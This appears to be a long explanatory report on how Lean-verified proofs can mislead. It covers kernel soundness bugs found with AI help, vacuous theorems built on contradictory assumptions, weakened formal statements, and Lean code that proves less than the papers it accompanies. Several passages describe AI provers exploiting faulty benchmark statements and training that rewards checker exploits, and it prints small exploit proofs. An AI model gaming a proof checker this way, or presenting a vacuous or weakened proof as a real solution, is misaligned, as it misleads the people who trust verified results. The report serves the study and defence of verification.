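For the matching score, Yang and colleagues used SBERT, a language model that turns text into lists of numbers so that software can compare meanings. The score flagged 15.2% of the DeepSeek items from the miniF2F test set as misaligned, meaning that the formal statement did not seem to match the problem in words. Experts on another project, ReForm, had found a rate within 1.2 percentage points of this. The agreement is encouraging but limited, because two methods can flag the same share of statements without flagging the same ones. The contrast with the axiom check is still large, since proofs that pass that check perfectly may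 prove statements that don't match the original problems.

### Faults in the kernel

All these checks depend on a kernel, and in the summer of 2026 people using AI found a series of faults in Lean's kernel. On 22 July the developers fixed one that Patrick Hulin had discovered with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a malicious metaprogram could exploit the fault to make the kernel accept a proof of `False`, from which any proposition follows. But the metaprogram had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it already had more direct ways to cheat. Comparator was safe because it replays the exported proof outside that process.

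The next fault was more serious. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. The disproof contained no `sorry`, and both Lean and nanoda accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of `False` and reported the fault. The developers pushed a fix within an hour.

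*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the bug to the way Lean's kernel handled nested inductive definitions. Lean users define many types inductively, by listing the ways to build their elements. A tree, for instance, can be a node with a list of smaller trees attached. This definition is nested because the type of trees appears inside another type, the type of lists. The kernel rewrites nested definitions into a simpler form. In certain cases the rewriting dropped part of the definition before the kernel had checked it, so a meaningless expression in that part could go undetected.

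Lean's front end would have rejected the expression, so the false disproof used a metaprogram that passed the definition directly to the kernel. Unlike Hulin's fault, this one persisted after export. The Lean Language Reference therefore warned that an attacker could exploit it even against Comparator.

The outside kernel nanoda checked the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but it also accepted the disproof. The version used was a week old and had an unrelated fault that made it wrongly accept the hidden expression. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda fault, and Bailey's project had a fix before Gopinathan reported Lean's. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, though he could not rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, thought instead that several faults came to light at once because models had recently become good enough to find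 them.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI later searched the kernel with an AI model specialised in cybersecurity and found further programming mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), published on 10 August, describes five soundness faults and a possible sixth. The five include Hulin's and the one behind the Collatz disproof. Two of the five could let a false proof pass Comparator if Comparator used only Lean's own kernel.

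De Moura published a second postmortem on 24 August, about the continuing search for soundness bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) then reported three more routes to a proof of `False`, again found by Selsam with OpenAI's internal models. In one, the kernel's result for a query could depend on earlier queries, and nanoda rejected the resulting exploits. Nanoda also accepted a false proof that used the second route. The third relied on a bug in the software that manages memory for Lean programs, so it did not affect kernels built without that software.

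Other proof assistants had similar trouble. In Rocq, people working with Claude found seven soundness faults.

According to Lean's release notes, the three September faults need deliberately constructed input. The earlier faults that de Moura discusses could be reached only through metaprogramming. A mathematician, or a model writing ordinary tactics, would be very unlikely to trigger any of them by accident. The risk comes from an author who is looking for a way to exploit the checker, or from a training process that rewards finding one.

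### Small kernels or more kernels

The Collatz episode also revived an old dispute about how to build a proof assistant. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) argued that Lean had made two mistakes. Isabelle, which Paulson created, belongs to a different tradition, in which the programming language ensures that only a few trusted functions can create a theorem, so the system does not have to store the full proof. Lean stores the full proof as a proof term, which its supporters say lets anyone recheck it with an independent program.

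Paulson replied that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. The independent checker nanoda had also wrongly accepted the Collatz disproof. He compared stored proofs to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere but that will not start when the first car breaks down.

Paulson also complained about what Lean's kernel has to do. Lean and Rocq build features such as inductive types into their kernels, while Isabelle and its relatives derive them from a few basic axioms. Deriving them takes much more work, but a mistake in the derivation cannot produce a contradiction. For anyone who cares about soundness above all, he recommended HOL Light or HOL4, which have very small kernels.

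De Moura drew the opposite lesson, that independent checkers work if users keep every kernel up to date. Fooling both kernels had taken two separate faults, one of which already had a fix. He also rejected a proposal to restrict metaprogramming, because an attacker can bypass the front end by writing Lean's binary files directly. The kernel therefore has to reject bad input whatever the front end allows.

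Paulson's point about the record looked weaker two days after his post, when de Moura reported that nanoda caught all the additional mistakes Selsam had found. But someone had gone looking for these faults, and nobody had been relying on a false theorem when nanoda rejected it. The fault that affected both kernels in September also shows that independent programmers can make the same mistake. Paulson was right about where the risk lies, since the Collatz fault and several later repairs involved inductive types, which his preferred systems keep out of the kernel.

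### Kernels with a proof of their own

Using more kernels makes a shared fault less likely, but a proof that a kernel accepts only valid theorems would rule out a whole class of faults. Mario Carneiro had been working for years on such a proof for lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean. In July 2026 the proof did not yet cover inductive types, and lean4lean's code for them followed the official kernel's and had the same fault.

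In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls looking for a quicker route on 30 July by asking Claude to build a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory. The checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but he abandoned it because it was too slow for practical use. One part survived as a separate tool, lean-inductive-models, which rebuilds complicated inductive types from a few basic ones. That tool later caught the exploits based on the kernel's changing answers.

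The eventual result was con-leche, a kernel written in Lean with a complete proof of consistency. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. Roughly, each type corresponds to a set, and each proof corresponds to an element of a set. `False` corresponds to the empty set, so it cannot have a proof.

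This guarantee assumes that the set theory is consistent, which few mathematicians doubt. It also relies on the official kernel, whose faults prompted the project, because that kernel checked the consistency proof. The circularity is limited, because an error in the proof would get through only if it coincided with a fault in the kernel, and the known faults needed carefully constructed input. A more practical worry is that the compiler could turn a correct program into a faulty one. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into Rust, and used a verification tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A compiler error would now have to affect both Lean and Rust in the same way.

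The extra assurance does not slow checking. According to de Moura, con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

### The Riemann hypothesis proof

These tools faced a much larger test on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They applied four tests that Xena had proposed the week before: whether the statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid.

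The first test was unusually easy because Mathlib already had a definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had examined before anyone had a proof. Under that definition, any complex number s at which the zeta function is zero has real part 1/2, unless s is 1 or one of the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Volunteers put this statement in a file that imported only Mathlib. Comparator and a separate comparison mode in con-leche both confirmed that Alpöge's theorem had the same statement.

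Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) documents many of the other checks, which he ran with the help of Claude Code. All 175,187 files compiled, and the main theorem used only the three standard axioms. The Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, so nobody had altered a Mathlib definition that the theorem statement relies on. Lean's kernel replayed every file successfully. The full exported proof was about 62 gigabytes. Nanoda accepted it after 28 minutes on 80 threads, and con-leche after just over three minutes on 64. Lean4lean accepted all the compiled files, though five needed a higher step limit.

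The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 did not support one of the proof's inductive types, so they declined to check the proof rather than rejecting it. A newer version of con-leche did support the type. The communities' statement the next day listed con-ron, too, among the checkers that had accepted the proof. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code themselves and obtained the same exported file.

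Few proofs will get this much attention. De Moura mentions a project of more than 50 million lines and proposed libraries of over a billion, and says the current way of using outside kernels cannot handle developments of that size.

### Whether models will look for faults

People directed the search in the cases above. Kumar's disproof and the "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem were demonstrations, and Selsam was testing the kernel. Breitner wrote in December 2026 that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone had asked it to, only publicity stunts that made an agent look devious. A year earlier, Rute (2025) had likewise written that AI exploiting Lean's quirks was "rare so far".

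Breitner was discussing agents that choose to look for a fault instead of writing a proof. DeepSeek's 7B model used the `apply?` bug without being asked to, but it had more likely learned a habit that training happened to reward, so it doesn't clearly contradict him. The kernel faults are harder to hit by chance, because a model that never writes metaprograms in training will not encounter them.

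Two specialists in formal verification have bet $256 on whether AI will produce a flawed Lean proof that passes Comparator. One predicts that somebody will post such a proof within a year, and that experienced Lean users will examine it for at least 48 hours before they find the flaw, which could be a fault in Lean or a subtle error in the statement. He argues that reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat, and that companies have strong reasons to train on Lean.

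His opponent, who writes Lean metaprograms for a living, also expects more soundness faults and more cheating, but is betting that experts will notice in time. Exploits tend to need unusual commands that a reviewer can search for, and they often break when someone inspects them in a different way. For example, the bad definition in the Collatz disproof causes an error when written out as ordinary Lean code. This is a good argument about faults in the software, but it is much less reassuring about errors in the trusted statement, which no kernel can detect and which would also decide the bet.

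## Theorems whose assumptions cannot all be true

If the assumptions of a trusted statement contradict one another, the theorem is true whatever its conclusion, which can make it easy to prove. Logicians call such a theorem vacuous. Its proof can pass every software check. The kernel accepts each step, the list of axioms looks normal, and Comparator finds that the proof matches the reference statement, because the contradiction is in the reference statement itself.

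### Why impossible assumptions prove anything

If a claim A and its negation both hold, then so does any other claim B. Since A holds, "A or B" holds, and since A also fails, B must hold. In Lean, `False` is a proposition with no proof, and the rule `False.elim` turns a proof of `False` into a proof of anything. The tactic `exfalso` uses this rule to replace the current goal with `False`, so the user must then find a contradiction in the assumptions.

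A theorem is a claim about all the objects that satisfy its assumptions. If no object satisfies them, the theorem is true whatever its conclusion, because there can be no counterexample. For example, "Every even prime greater than 2 ends in 7" is true because there are no even primes greater than 2.

### A contradiction that one tactic finds

Suppose an exercise gives x² + y² = 6 and xy = 4 and asks for (x + y)². Adding twice the second equation to the first gives 14, and nothing looks wrong. But subtracting twice the second equation gives (x − y)² = −2, which is impossible for real numbers. Complex numbers would satisfy both equations, so a translator who chooses ℝ instead of ℂ empties the exercise. Lean then accepts any conclusion:

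```
theorem large_sum (x y : ℝ)
    (h₁ : x ^ 2 + y ^ 2 = 6) (h₂ : x * y = 4) :
    x + y > 1000 := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (x - y)]
```

The tactic `nlinarith` assumes the negation of the conclusion and looks for a contradiction. Here it finds one in h₁, h₂ and the hint alone, so the proof does not depend on the number 1000. The script is identical to the genuine proof of x² + y² ≥ 2xy at the start of this report. Searching for `exfalso` would miss this proof because the script does not contain that word.

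### Impossible assumptions in benchmarks

In the miniF2F problem mathd_algebra_275, the fourth root of 11 raised to the power 3x − 3 equals 1/5, and the task is to find the same root raised to the power 6x + 2. The answer, 121/25, takes a few lines of work with exponents. The Lean version wrote the fourth root as 11 to the power `(1 / 4)`. Lean treated this 1 and 4 as natural numbers, whose division drops the remainder, so the exponent was 0 and the root became 1. The theorem's hypothesis therefore reduced to 1 = 1/5.

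In *ProverBench* (Rute, 2025), a Zulip discussion about another benchmark, Thomas Zhu reported the fault. A single command, `norm_num at h`, simplifies the assumption to `False` and finishes the proof. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had proved the theorem using `exfalso`, while Kimina-Prover had not solved it. The problem is in the test set, so discounting it would lower DeepSeek's score from 217 to 216 of 244. The AI company Harmonic had already fixed the statement in its copy of miniF2F, but the copies that DeepSeek and Kimina's developers used still had the fault.

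Zhu suspected that reinforcement learning had taught DeepSeek's model to recognise and exploit such errors. The model writes a whole proof before Lean runs it, so the `exfalso` suggests that it anticipated a contradiction. But one proof is not enough to tell whether this behaviour came from reinforcement learning.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a similar flaw in an early version of a harder problem from CombiBench, a benchmark of 100 combinatorics problems. Given an infinite word made of the letters a and b that repeats with minimal period N, where N is greater than 2ⁿ, the task is to prove that at least n different finite words appear inside it in a certain rich pattern. The Lean version expressed minimality by assuming that no natural number below N is a period. But 0 is a natural number below N, and shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so 0 is a period of every word.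 A model-generated proof included a comment explaining this contradiction, derived `False` from it, and stopped without mentioning the pattern. Requiring the smaller period to be positive fixes the statement.

ProverBench, which DeepSeek released alongside its V2 prover, had contradictions in its axioms. One problem concerns a linear function T with T(1, 0) = 3 and T(0, 1) = −5. The file introduced T as an arbitrary linear function and then declared the two values as axioms, which in Lean meant that every linear function of this type has those values. Eric Wieser derived `False` in one line by applying the first axiom to the function that is zero everywhere. A legitimate proof would need the same axioms, so `#print axioms` cannot distinguish it from a proof that exploits the contradiction.

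Alex Meiburg estimated that about a third of the ProverBench problems contained axioms. These are not all necessarily contradictory, since some only carry over the answer to an earlier part of a problem. Rute thought the faulty ones might have inflated DeepSeek's score on the benchmark, but nobody in the discussion examined the proofs to find out.

### The zeros of a Fresnel integral

The contradiction can also depend on advanced mathematics. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) describes a project that uses AI agents to translate the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions (DLMF), a standard reference work, into Lean. Entry 7.13.5 concerns the Fresnel integral C(z), which has infinitely many zeros in the first quadrant of the complex plane, where the real and imaginary parts are both positive. The DLMF orders these zeros by increasing absolute value and gives approximate formulas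 for the real and imaginary parts of zeros far along in that order.

The Lean version made four assumptions about a sequence of complex numbers:

- Every term is a zero of C.
- Every term lies in the first quadrant.
- The real parts strictly increase.
- Every zero in the first quadrant appears in the sequence.

The third assumption orders the zeros by real part instead of absolute value. Far along the DLMF's list, the zeros have large real parts and tiny imaginary parts. But C has a mirror symmetry, so if x + iy is a zero, y + ix is one too. The first quadrant therefore also contains zeros with arbitrarily small real parts. The fourth assumption requires the sequence to include all of these zeros, but under the third, no term can have a smaller real part than the first term.

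Restoring the absolute value alone would not repair the statement. A zero and its mirror image have the same absolute value, so no strictly increasing list can contain both.

Mei and Douglas had tested the statement by back-translation. One language model put the Lean code into plain English without seeing its comments, and a second compared the result with the DLMF entry and judged the translation faithful. Several other automatic judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 working directly from the Lean code, also accepted the statement, and the proof compiled. These judges missed that one version used the real part where the other used the absolute value, and they missed the contradiction this caused.

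Of the methods compared, only the project's vacuity check caught the fault. This is weaker evidence for the check than it seems, because Mei and Douglas built it in response to a review of the proof that had exposed the same contradiction.

### Testing a statement or its proof

The most direct test is to keep the assumptions, replace the conclusion with `False` and look for a proof. If Lean accepts one, the assumptions are contradictory. Ammanamanchi and colleagues automated this with two standard tactics, `omega` and `simp`, which can detect that an integer is required to be both below and above 0. These tactics would probably not find the contradiction in the Fresnel zeros example. Software verifiers use the same idea. Certora's *Common Pitfalls* recommends rerunning each check with the program's assertions replaced by a single `assert false`, because if that run also passes, the original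 pass was meaningless.

Where a finished proof exists, Mei and Douglas use it to look for the contradiction:

1. Replace the theorem's conclusion with an opaque proposition, a name about which Lean knows nothing.
2. Leave the assumptions and the proof as they are.
3. Compile the file again.

If the proof still compiles with an arbitrary proposition as its conclusion, it also proves `False`, so the assumptions must be contradictory. The one-line proof of `large_sum` correctly fails this test.

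However, the opaque-conclusion test examines only one proof of a theorem, so it can miss that the theorem is vacuous. In the exercise above, someone can prove that (x + y)² = 14 by adding the equations, without noticing that no real numbers satisfy them. That proof depends on the number 14 and will not compile with an opaque conclusion, so the test misses the contradiction. It can also miss a proof that splits the conclusion into parts and derives the same contradiction for each, because an opaque proposition cannot be split.

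A less demanding test tries a few simple tactics on the original statement and flags it if one of them works. This needs no existing proof and would catch mathd_algebra_275 if the tactics include `norm_num at h`, but it can also flag theorems that are merely easy. Beyond Compilation is a set of graduate-level problems without complete proofs, so Mei and Douglas could use only this part of their vacuity check on it. The test flagged 23 statements, 10 of which were false alarms according to expert review. On ProofNet, 3 of the 4 flags were false alarms.

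None of these tests can show that the assumptions are consistent. To show that, someone has to give an object that satisfies them all. If the exercise had given x² + y² = 5 and xy = 2, the pair x = 1 and y = 2 would show that the assumptions are consistent, and Lean could check it. The difficulty is finding the object, which for the Fresnel entry would be an infinite sequence together with a proof that it includes every zero.

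An example that satisfies the assumptions also has to be typical of the problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give a problem about numbers a₁ < a₂ < … < aₙ arranged in a circle, so that the term after the last is the first. The Lean version included this repeated term in the strictly increasing sequence, which is impossible for any n above 0. For n = 0, the sequence has a single term and both assumptions hold. No one can therefore derive `False` from the assumptions as printed, but the theorem is vacuously true in every case the problem was about.

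### Why a failed search does not show consistency

A search for a contradiction can fail because there is none, because the prover is too weak, or because it ran out of time. More attempts help only with contradictions the prover is able to find. No prover, however good, can decide for every theorem whether anything satisfies its assumptions. A theorem can assume a polynomial equation with integer coefficients, and in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no program can decide for every such equation whether it has an integer solution.

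Developers who filter statements automatically therefore remove only the contradictions their tools can find. For DeepSeek's first prover, described in *DeepSeek-Prover*, Xin, Guo and colleagues (2024) collected 869,659 problems from the internet and had a model translate them into Lean. They discarded statements that the model rated as poor or only fair, then had it try to prove `False` from the assumptions of the others, a step they called hypothesis rejection. One statement assumed that every complex number z satisfies z² = −1, z³ = −1 and z⁶ = 1. The model refuted this assumption by setting z = 1. The two filters left 712,073 statements, but the paper doesn't report how many hypothesis rejection removed.

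The paper's appendix nevertheless presents a vacuous theorem as an example of successful translation. The theorem defines f(x) = x³ − ax − 1 and claims that a = 3 if every x with f(x) ≤ 0 is either below −1 or above 1. This condition never holds, because f(0) = −1 for every a, and 0 is neither below −1 nor above 1. The translation is accurate, and the original problem was already vacuous.

This example also shows a gap in the test. The Lean code places the impossible condition after the colon, as the first half of an "if … then" conclusion. Replacing everything after the colon with `False` removes the condition too, leaving only the definition of f, which is not contradictory. To catch the problem, the filter would first have had to move the condition in with the other assumptions.

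Another step in the same pipeline did not protect against contradictory assumptions. To avoid wasting time on false statements, Xin and colleagues searched for a proof of each conclusion and a proof of its negation at the same time, under the same assumptions. They stopped when either search succeeded and trained on the result. If the assumptions are contradictory, both the conclusion and its negation have proofs, so a vacuous statement that hypothesis rejection missed could enter the training data whichever search succeeded.

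Even this imperfect filter would have helped with DeepSeek's later benchmark, ProverBench, where a one-line proof derives `False` from the false axiom about T. Rute was surprised that DeepSeek had apparently not run its earlier test on this benchmark.

### The older theory from hardware verification

Hardware engineers had run into this problem by the 1990s. They use model checkers, programs that test whether a circuit design satisfies a property such as "every request is eventually followed by a grant". A design in which no request can ever occur passes this test vacuously. Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa were the first to treat such passes formally, in 1997. *Regular Vacuity* (2005) quotes them as reporting that "typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously" when engineers first check a new design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the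 design, its specification or its modelled environment.

Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi gave a general definition. A design satisfies a property vacuously if at least one part of the property could be replaced with anything and the design would still satisfy it. For example, if requests never occur, a design satisfies "if a request occurs, a grant follows", and it would still do so if "a grant follows" were replaced with any other claim. The opaque-conclusion test makes the same kind of replacement in a theorem.

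Checking for vacuity in this sense often takes a manageable amount of computation. *LASA* (2025), which covers hardware properties written by language models, puts the upper bound at roughly the computation for one model-checking run multiplied by the length of the property. The amount can rise steeply when the same part of the property occurs several times. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), commercial model checkers now include vacuity checks as standard.

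The theory needs some changes to apply to Lean. A model checker can decide automatically whether a finite design satisfies the altered property, but in Lean someone has to find a proof. A theorem also isn't a claim about one particular design, so a closer match is what *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* calls an inherently vacuous specification, one that every system satisfies vacuously.

Kupferman and Vardi's definition would also be too broad, because it covers any part that makes no difference, including an assumption the proof does not need. A theorem with an unnecessary assumption can still be a good theorem. Ben-David and Kupferman's *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* reports a similar complaint from hardware engineers, who find some vacuity warnings meaningless. That is hard to reconcile with IBM's claim that vacuity "always" points to a real problem.

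The 20% rate comes from first drafts of hardware specifications, so it is weak evidence about translated mathematics. Ammanamanchi and colleagues do not report a separate count of vacuous theorems in their audit, and their checker could find only contradictions that its two tactics could prove.

### Is spotting the contradiction a form of reasoning?

Many good proofs derive a contradiction from assumptions that cannot all hold. Fermat's Last Theorem can be written with the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ as an assumption and `False` as the conclusion, so that proving the theorem means showing that the assumptions cannot all be true. Ordinary proofs also use contradictions to rule out individual cases. In the thread that Jiang started, Deming Xu posted a DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proof that the only real number whose cube is 8 is 2. The model factored x³ − 8 into (x − 2)(x² + 2x + 4) and had to rule out the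 case where the second factor is zero. It rewrote that factor as (x + 1)² + 3, which is never zero, and closed the case with `exfalso`. The theorem's own assumption, x³ = 8, can be true, so a ban on `exfalso` would reject a sound proof.

The objection is strongest for the Fresnel entry. Deriving `False` there takes real mathematics, because a prover has to know where the zeros lie and use the symmetry of C. The derivation proves that no sequence satisfies the four assumptions, but it provides no evidence for the approximate formulas in the DLMF, which the theorem was supposed to prove.

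The prover deserves much less credit for mathd_algebra_275. Once Lean evaluates the exponent, the assumptions imply that 1 = 1/5, and `norm_num` finds the contradiction unaided. The CombiBench proof falls in between, because noticing that 0 counts as a period takes careful reading of the Lean code but shows no ability to solve the combinatorics problem.

A person who noticed any of these contradictions would normally report that the problem was faulty. A pipeline can also use a prover's output to identify faulty problems. The first DeepSeek-Prover's filter removed a statement from the data if the prover could derive `False` from its assumptions. When DeepSeek scored V2 on miniF2F, however, it counted the same kind of proof as a solved problem.

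## Formal statements that say less than the problem they stand for

A formal statement can have consistent assumptions and still not express the intended theorem. The dangerous mistakes weaken the statement, so that it follows from the intended theorem but does not imply it. A weaker statement is usually easier to prove, so a prover that cannot solve the real problem may still earn the reward. Mistakes that make the statement false do little harm, because no proof will compile.

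Mistakenly allowing an extra case can make a claim about all numbers harder to prove, but it can make a claim that some number exists easier to prove. Xena's miswritten version of Fermat's Last Theorem is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0. Suppose a problem instead asks whether there are natural numbers a, b and c with a³ + b³ = c³. The intended answer is no, but allowing 0 makes the answer yes, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

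### How a statement loses content

Lean gives a value to many expressions that mathematicians leave undefined. Mathlib's users find this convenient, because they can write 1/x without first proving that x is not 0, and it causes no contradictions. But it makes some strange theorems true:

| Convention in Lean | A theorem it makes true |
|---|---|
| Subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0 | 3 − 5 = 0 |
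| Division by 0 gives 0 | Some real number x satisfies 1/x = 0 |
| The least element of an empty set of natural numbers is 0 | The least natural number smaller than itself is 0 |

Problems that ask for an answer lose content in another way. A theorem has to assert something, so whoever formalises "find x" often writes the answer into the statement. Tom Chen complained on Lean's Zulip chat in 2022 that papers were reporting solved Olympiad problems when their provers had solved much weaker versions, which had misled him. One example in the discussion was the first problem of the 1961 International Mathematical Olympiad, whose formal version OpenAI had acknowledged was weaker. The original gives three equations:

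x + y + z = a, x² + y² + z² = b², xy = z²

The first problem of the 1961 International Mathematical Olympiad gives the equations x + y + z = a, x² + y² + z² = b² and xy = z². Contestants had to solve them for x, y and z, and find the conditions on a and b under which the solutions are distinct positive numbers. The version in miniF2F supplies the conditions, a > 0 and b² < a² < 3b², and requires only a proof that they are necessary. That proof takes two lines and doesn't use the third equation. Expanding a² gives b² plus some positive products, and 3b² − a² equals (x − y)² + (y − z)² + (z − x)², which is positive.

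Leaving the answer blank for the prover to fill in creates a different loophole. If the task is to find all numbers with some property, the prover can define its answer as the set of all numbers with that property, which makes the proof of correctness trivial. Comparator does not check the value of such an answer, so somebody has to read it.

The way a formal statement joins its parts can also make it trivial to prove. The official Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, offers a choice of results to prove, some asserting that smooth solutions always exist and others that they can break down. A mathematician has to prove one of these results, but a theorem that joins them all with "or" is nearly trivial, because one alternative holds if solutions always exist and another holds if they don't. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a collection of formal statements, therefore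 deliberately leaves out the combined version, except as a warning, with a proof that uses no fluid dynamics.

### One pair of primes for every even number

Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. In December 2026, Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, built a weak version of it on purpose, to see whether it would pass Lean's strictest checks. The intended claim was that every even n from 6 upwards is the sum of two odd primes p and q. Instead of requiring p + q = n, the formal statement required a difference to be 0, using the subtraction that stops at 0. A theorem with the same fault looks like this:

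```
theorem not_goldbach (n : ℕ) (hn : 6 ≤ n) (he : Even n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p ≠ 2 ∧ q ≠ 2 ∧
      (p + q) - n = 0 :=
  ⟨3, 3, by norm_num, by norm_num, by norm_num, by norm_num, by omega⟩
```

For Lean's natural numbers, p + q − n = 0 means only that p + q is at most n, whereas for integers it means that p + q = n. The pair 3 and 3 adds up to 6, so it satisfies the equation for every n in the theorem.

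Karazoupis submitted such a proof to Comparator Live, running Lean 4.36.0, and it passed all six kernel checks. The file contained no `sorry` and no added axioms, and it used the standard definitions of arithmetic and primes. Karazoupis then used ordinary integers to test the pair of numbers the proof gives for every even number from 6 to 2,000,000. The pair was right for 6 and wrong for the other 999,997. For n = 20, the proof gives 3 and 3, which add up to 6.

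The audit did more than was necessary, since a single wrong target shows that the theorem is not Goldbach's conjecture. Using several kernels guards against a fault in one of them, but here all six correctly accepted a proof of the wrong statement, so a seventh would not have helped.

Karazoupis planted the fault, so the experiment does not show that models write such statements. Most Lean users would also notice the fault in a theorem this short. They would be less likely to notice it in one definition among thousands of files, which is the case that worries Karazoupis.

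### Loopholes in the original wording

A translation can also be faithful to a source that is badly worded. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems in papers over several decades, often in a sentence or two, and a website run by Thomas Bloom collects them. AI companies began working through the list in 2025.

In November 2025 Aristotle, a prover made by Harmonic, proved a version of Erdős problem 124 in Lean. The problem is whether, for a given set of bases such as 3, 4 and 7, every large enough number is a sum of powers of those bases, with each power of each base used at most once. In the version that Aristotle solved, 1 counts as the zeroth power of every base, which makes the problem much easier because small numbers are available to fill gaps. Erdős and three co-authors had also posed a harder version that excludes the small powers, and Aristotle's proof did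 not settle it. Proving the easier version was not cheating, because Erdős had published that version too, apparently without noticing how easy it was.

Google DeepMind measured how often this happens in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), a study of 700 Erdős problems then listed as open. Mathematicians graded 200 candidate solutions that had passed an automatic filter. They judged 137 to be fundamentally flawed and 63 to be technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 answered the question in a meaningful way. The other 50 solved a reading of the problem that Erdős almost certainly didn't mean. The solutions were in ordinary English, so these figures don't measure Lean's reliability, but Lean would also accept a correct formal proof of any of those 50 readings.

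About four in five of the correct solutions therefore did not address the intended problem, although most Erdős problems are not badly worded. A system that tries hundreds of hard problems will succeed most often where an error in the wording has made the problem easy, so faulty statements are far more common among the solved problems than in the list as a whole.

The same selection makes provers useful for finding faulty formalisations. *Formal Conjectures*, a collection of more than 2,600 Lean statements, over 1,000 of them open research problems, invites users to report or correct such faults. An unexpectedly easy proof is a good reason to report one. Corrections can remove solved problems from a prover's score, as happened when DeepSeek's PutnamBench total fell from 49 to 47.

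### Code that proves a smaller theorem

In the problem 124 case, Lean at least checked the theorem that Harmonic announced. When a paper comes with Lean code, the code can cover much less than the paper, though a reader may assume that Lean checked what the paper claims.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, each with the company as its only author. According to the mathematician Benjamin Friedman's essay *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), OpenAI's models spent an average of three hours on each result. Kevin Buzzard, who writes the Xena blog, counted 290 theorems in the release that came with Lean code. For around 38 of them, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem.

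OpenAI described the files only as Lean code that goes with the papers, and some of them prove intermediate results. Buzzard had the impression that OpenAI published before finishing some of the formalisations.

Buzzard's example is an OpenAI paper on Lech's conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960. The conjecture compares the multiplicities of two related rings, numbers that measure how complicated each ring is at a point. OpenAI claims to prove it for rings of any dimension and characteristic. But the main theorem in the Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement but not the headline result. The file is in a folder of Comparator challenges, so Comparator can confirm that a proof matches its challenge without checking the conjecture in the paper's title.

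Buzzard complained that for many of the papers nobody had yet compared the statements or run the other tests, though he had no reason to think the rest of the code was faulty. OpenAI has retracted three papers from the release because of a sign error, but those papers did not come with Lean code.

Friedman also objects that when he believes a result because Lean has verified it, without following the argument himself, he is appealing to authority. He thinks mathematicians come to know a theorem by trying to doubt it and failing. That is a reasonable account of understanding, though few mathematicians meet this standard for the results they cite. His worry has more force for the 38 theorems, because a reader who trusts the Lean label is relying on a check of the main theorem that never took place.

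### The Navier–Stokes dispute

A month before that release, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Quanta Magazine reported that 10,000 AI agents had found a case in which the equations "blow up", meaning that a smooth flow develops a singularity. OpenAI published a paper in ordinary mathematical English, along with a Lean proof that it described as a formalisation of the paper's results.

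In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) accept that the Lean code establishes the main theorem. But they argue that the Lean proof does not verify the English proof, because the two use different lemmas and methods.

In a small experiment, ChatGPT was given an incorrect proof that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0 whenever x is at least −1, and asked to write the same argument in Lean. The claim is true, but the proof used the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 at x = 0, where p(x) is 1. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)². This established the claim, but someone who wanted to check the original proof could have wrongly concluded that it was correct because the Lean code compiled.

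The first example from OpenAI's work is an estimate in Lemma 8.6 for a smooth function F that repeats in two directions and has average 0. An operator N differentiates functions along a fixed slanted direction, and N⁻¹ reverses this. The lemma bounds N⁻¹F and its first m derivatives by a constant times the size of F and its first m + 4 derivatives. The bound in the closest Lean theorem uses m + 5 derivatives of F, so it is weaker.

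The extra derivative comes from how each proof adds up an infinite series. One can write F as a sum of waves, each with a frequency k, which is a pair of whole numbers. The calculation in the paper runs as follows:

1. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the wave at frequency k has size at most a constant times (1 + |k|) to the power −(m + 4).
2. Reversing N can multiply this by a constant times 1 + |k|.
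3. Taking m derivatives multiplies it by at most a constant times (1 + |k|) to the power m.
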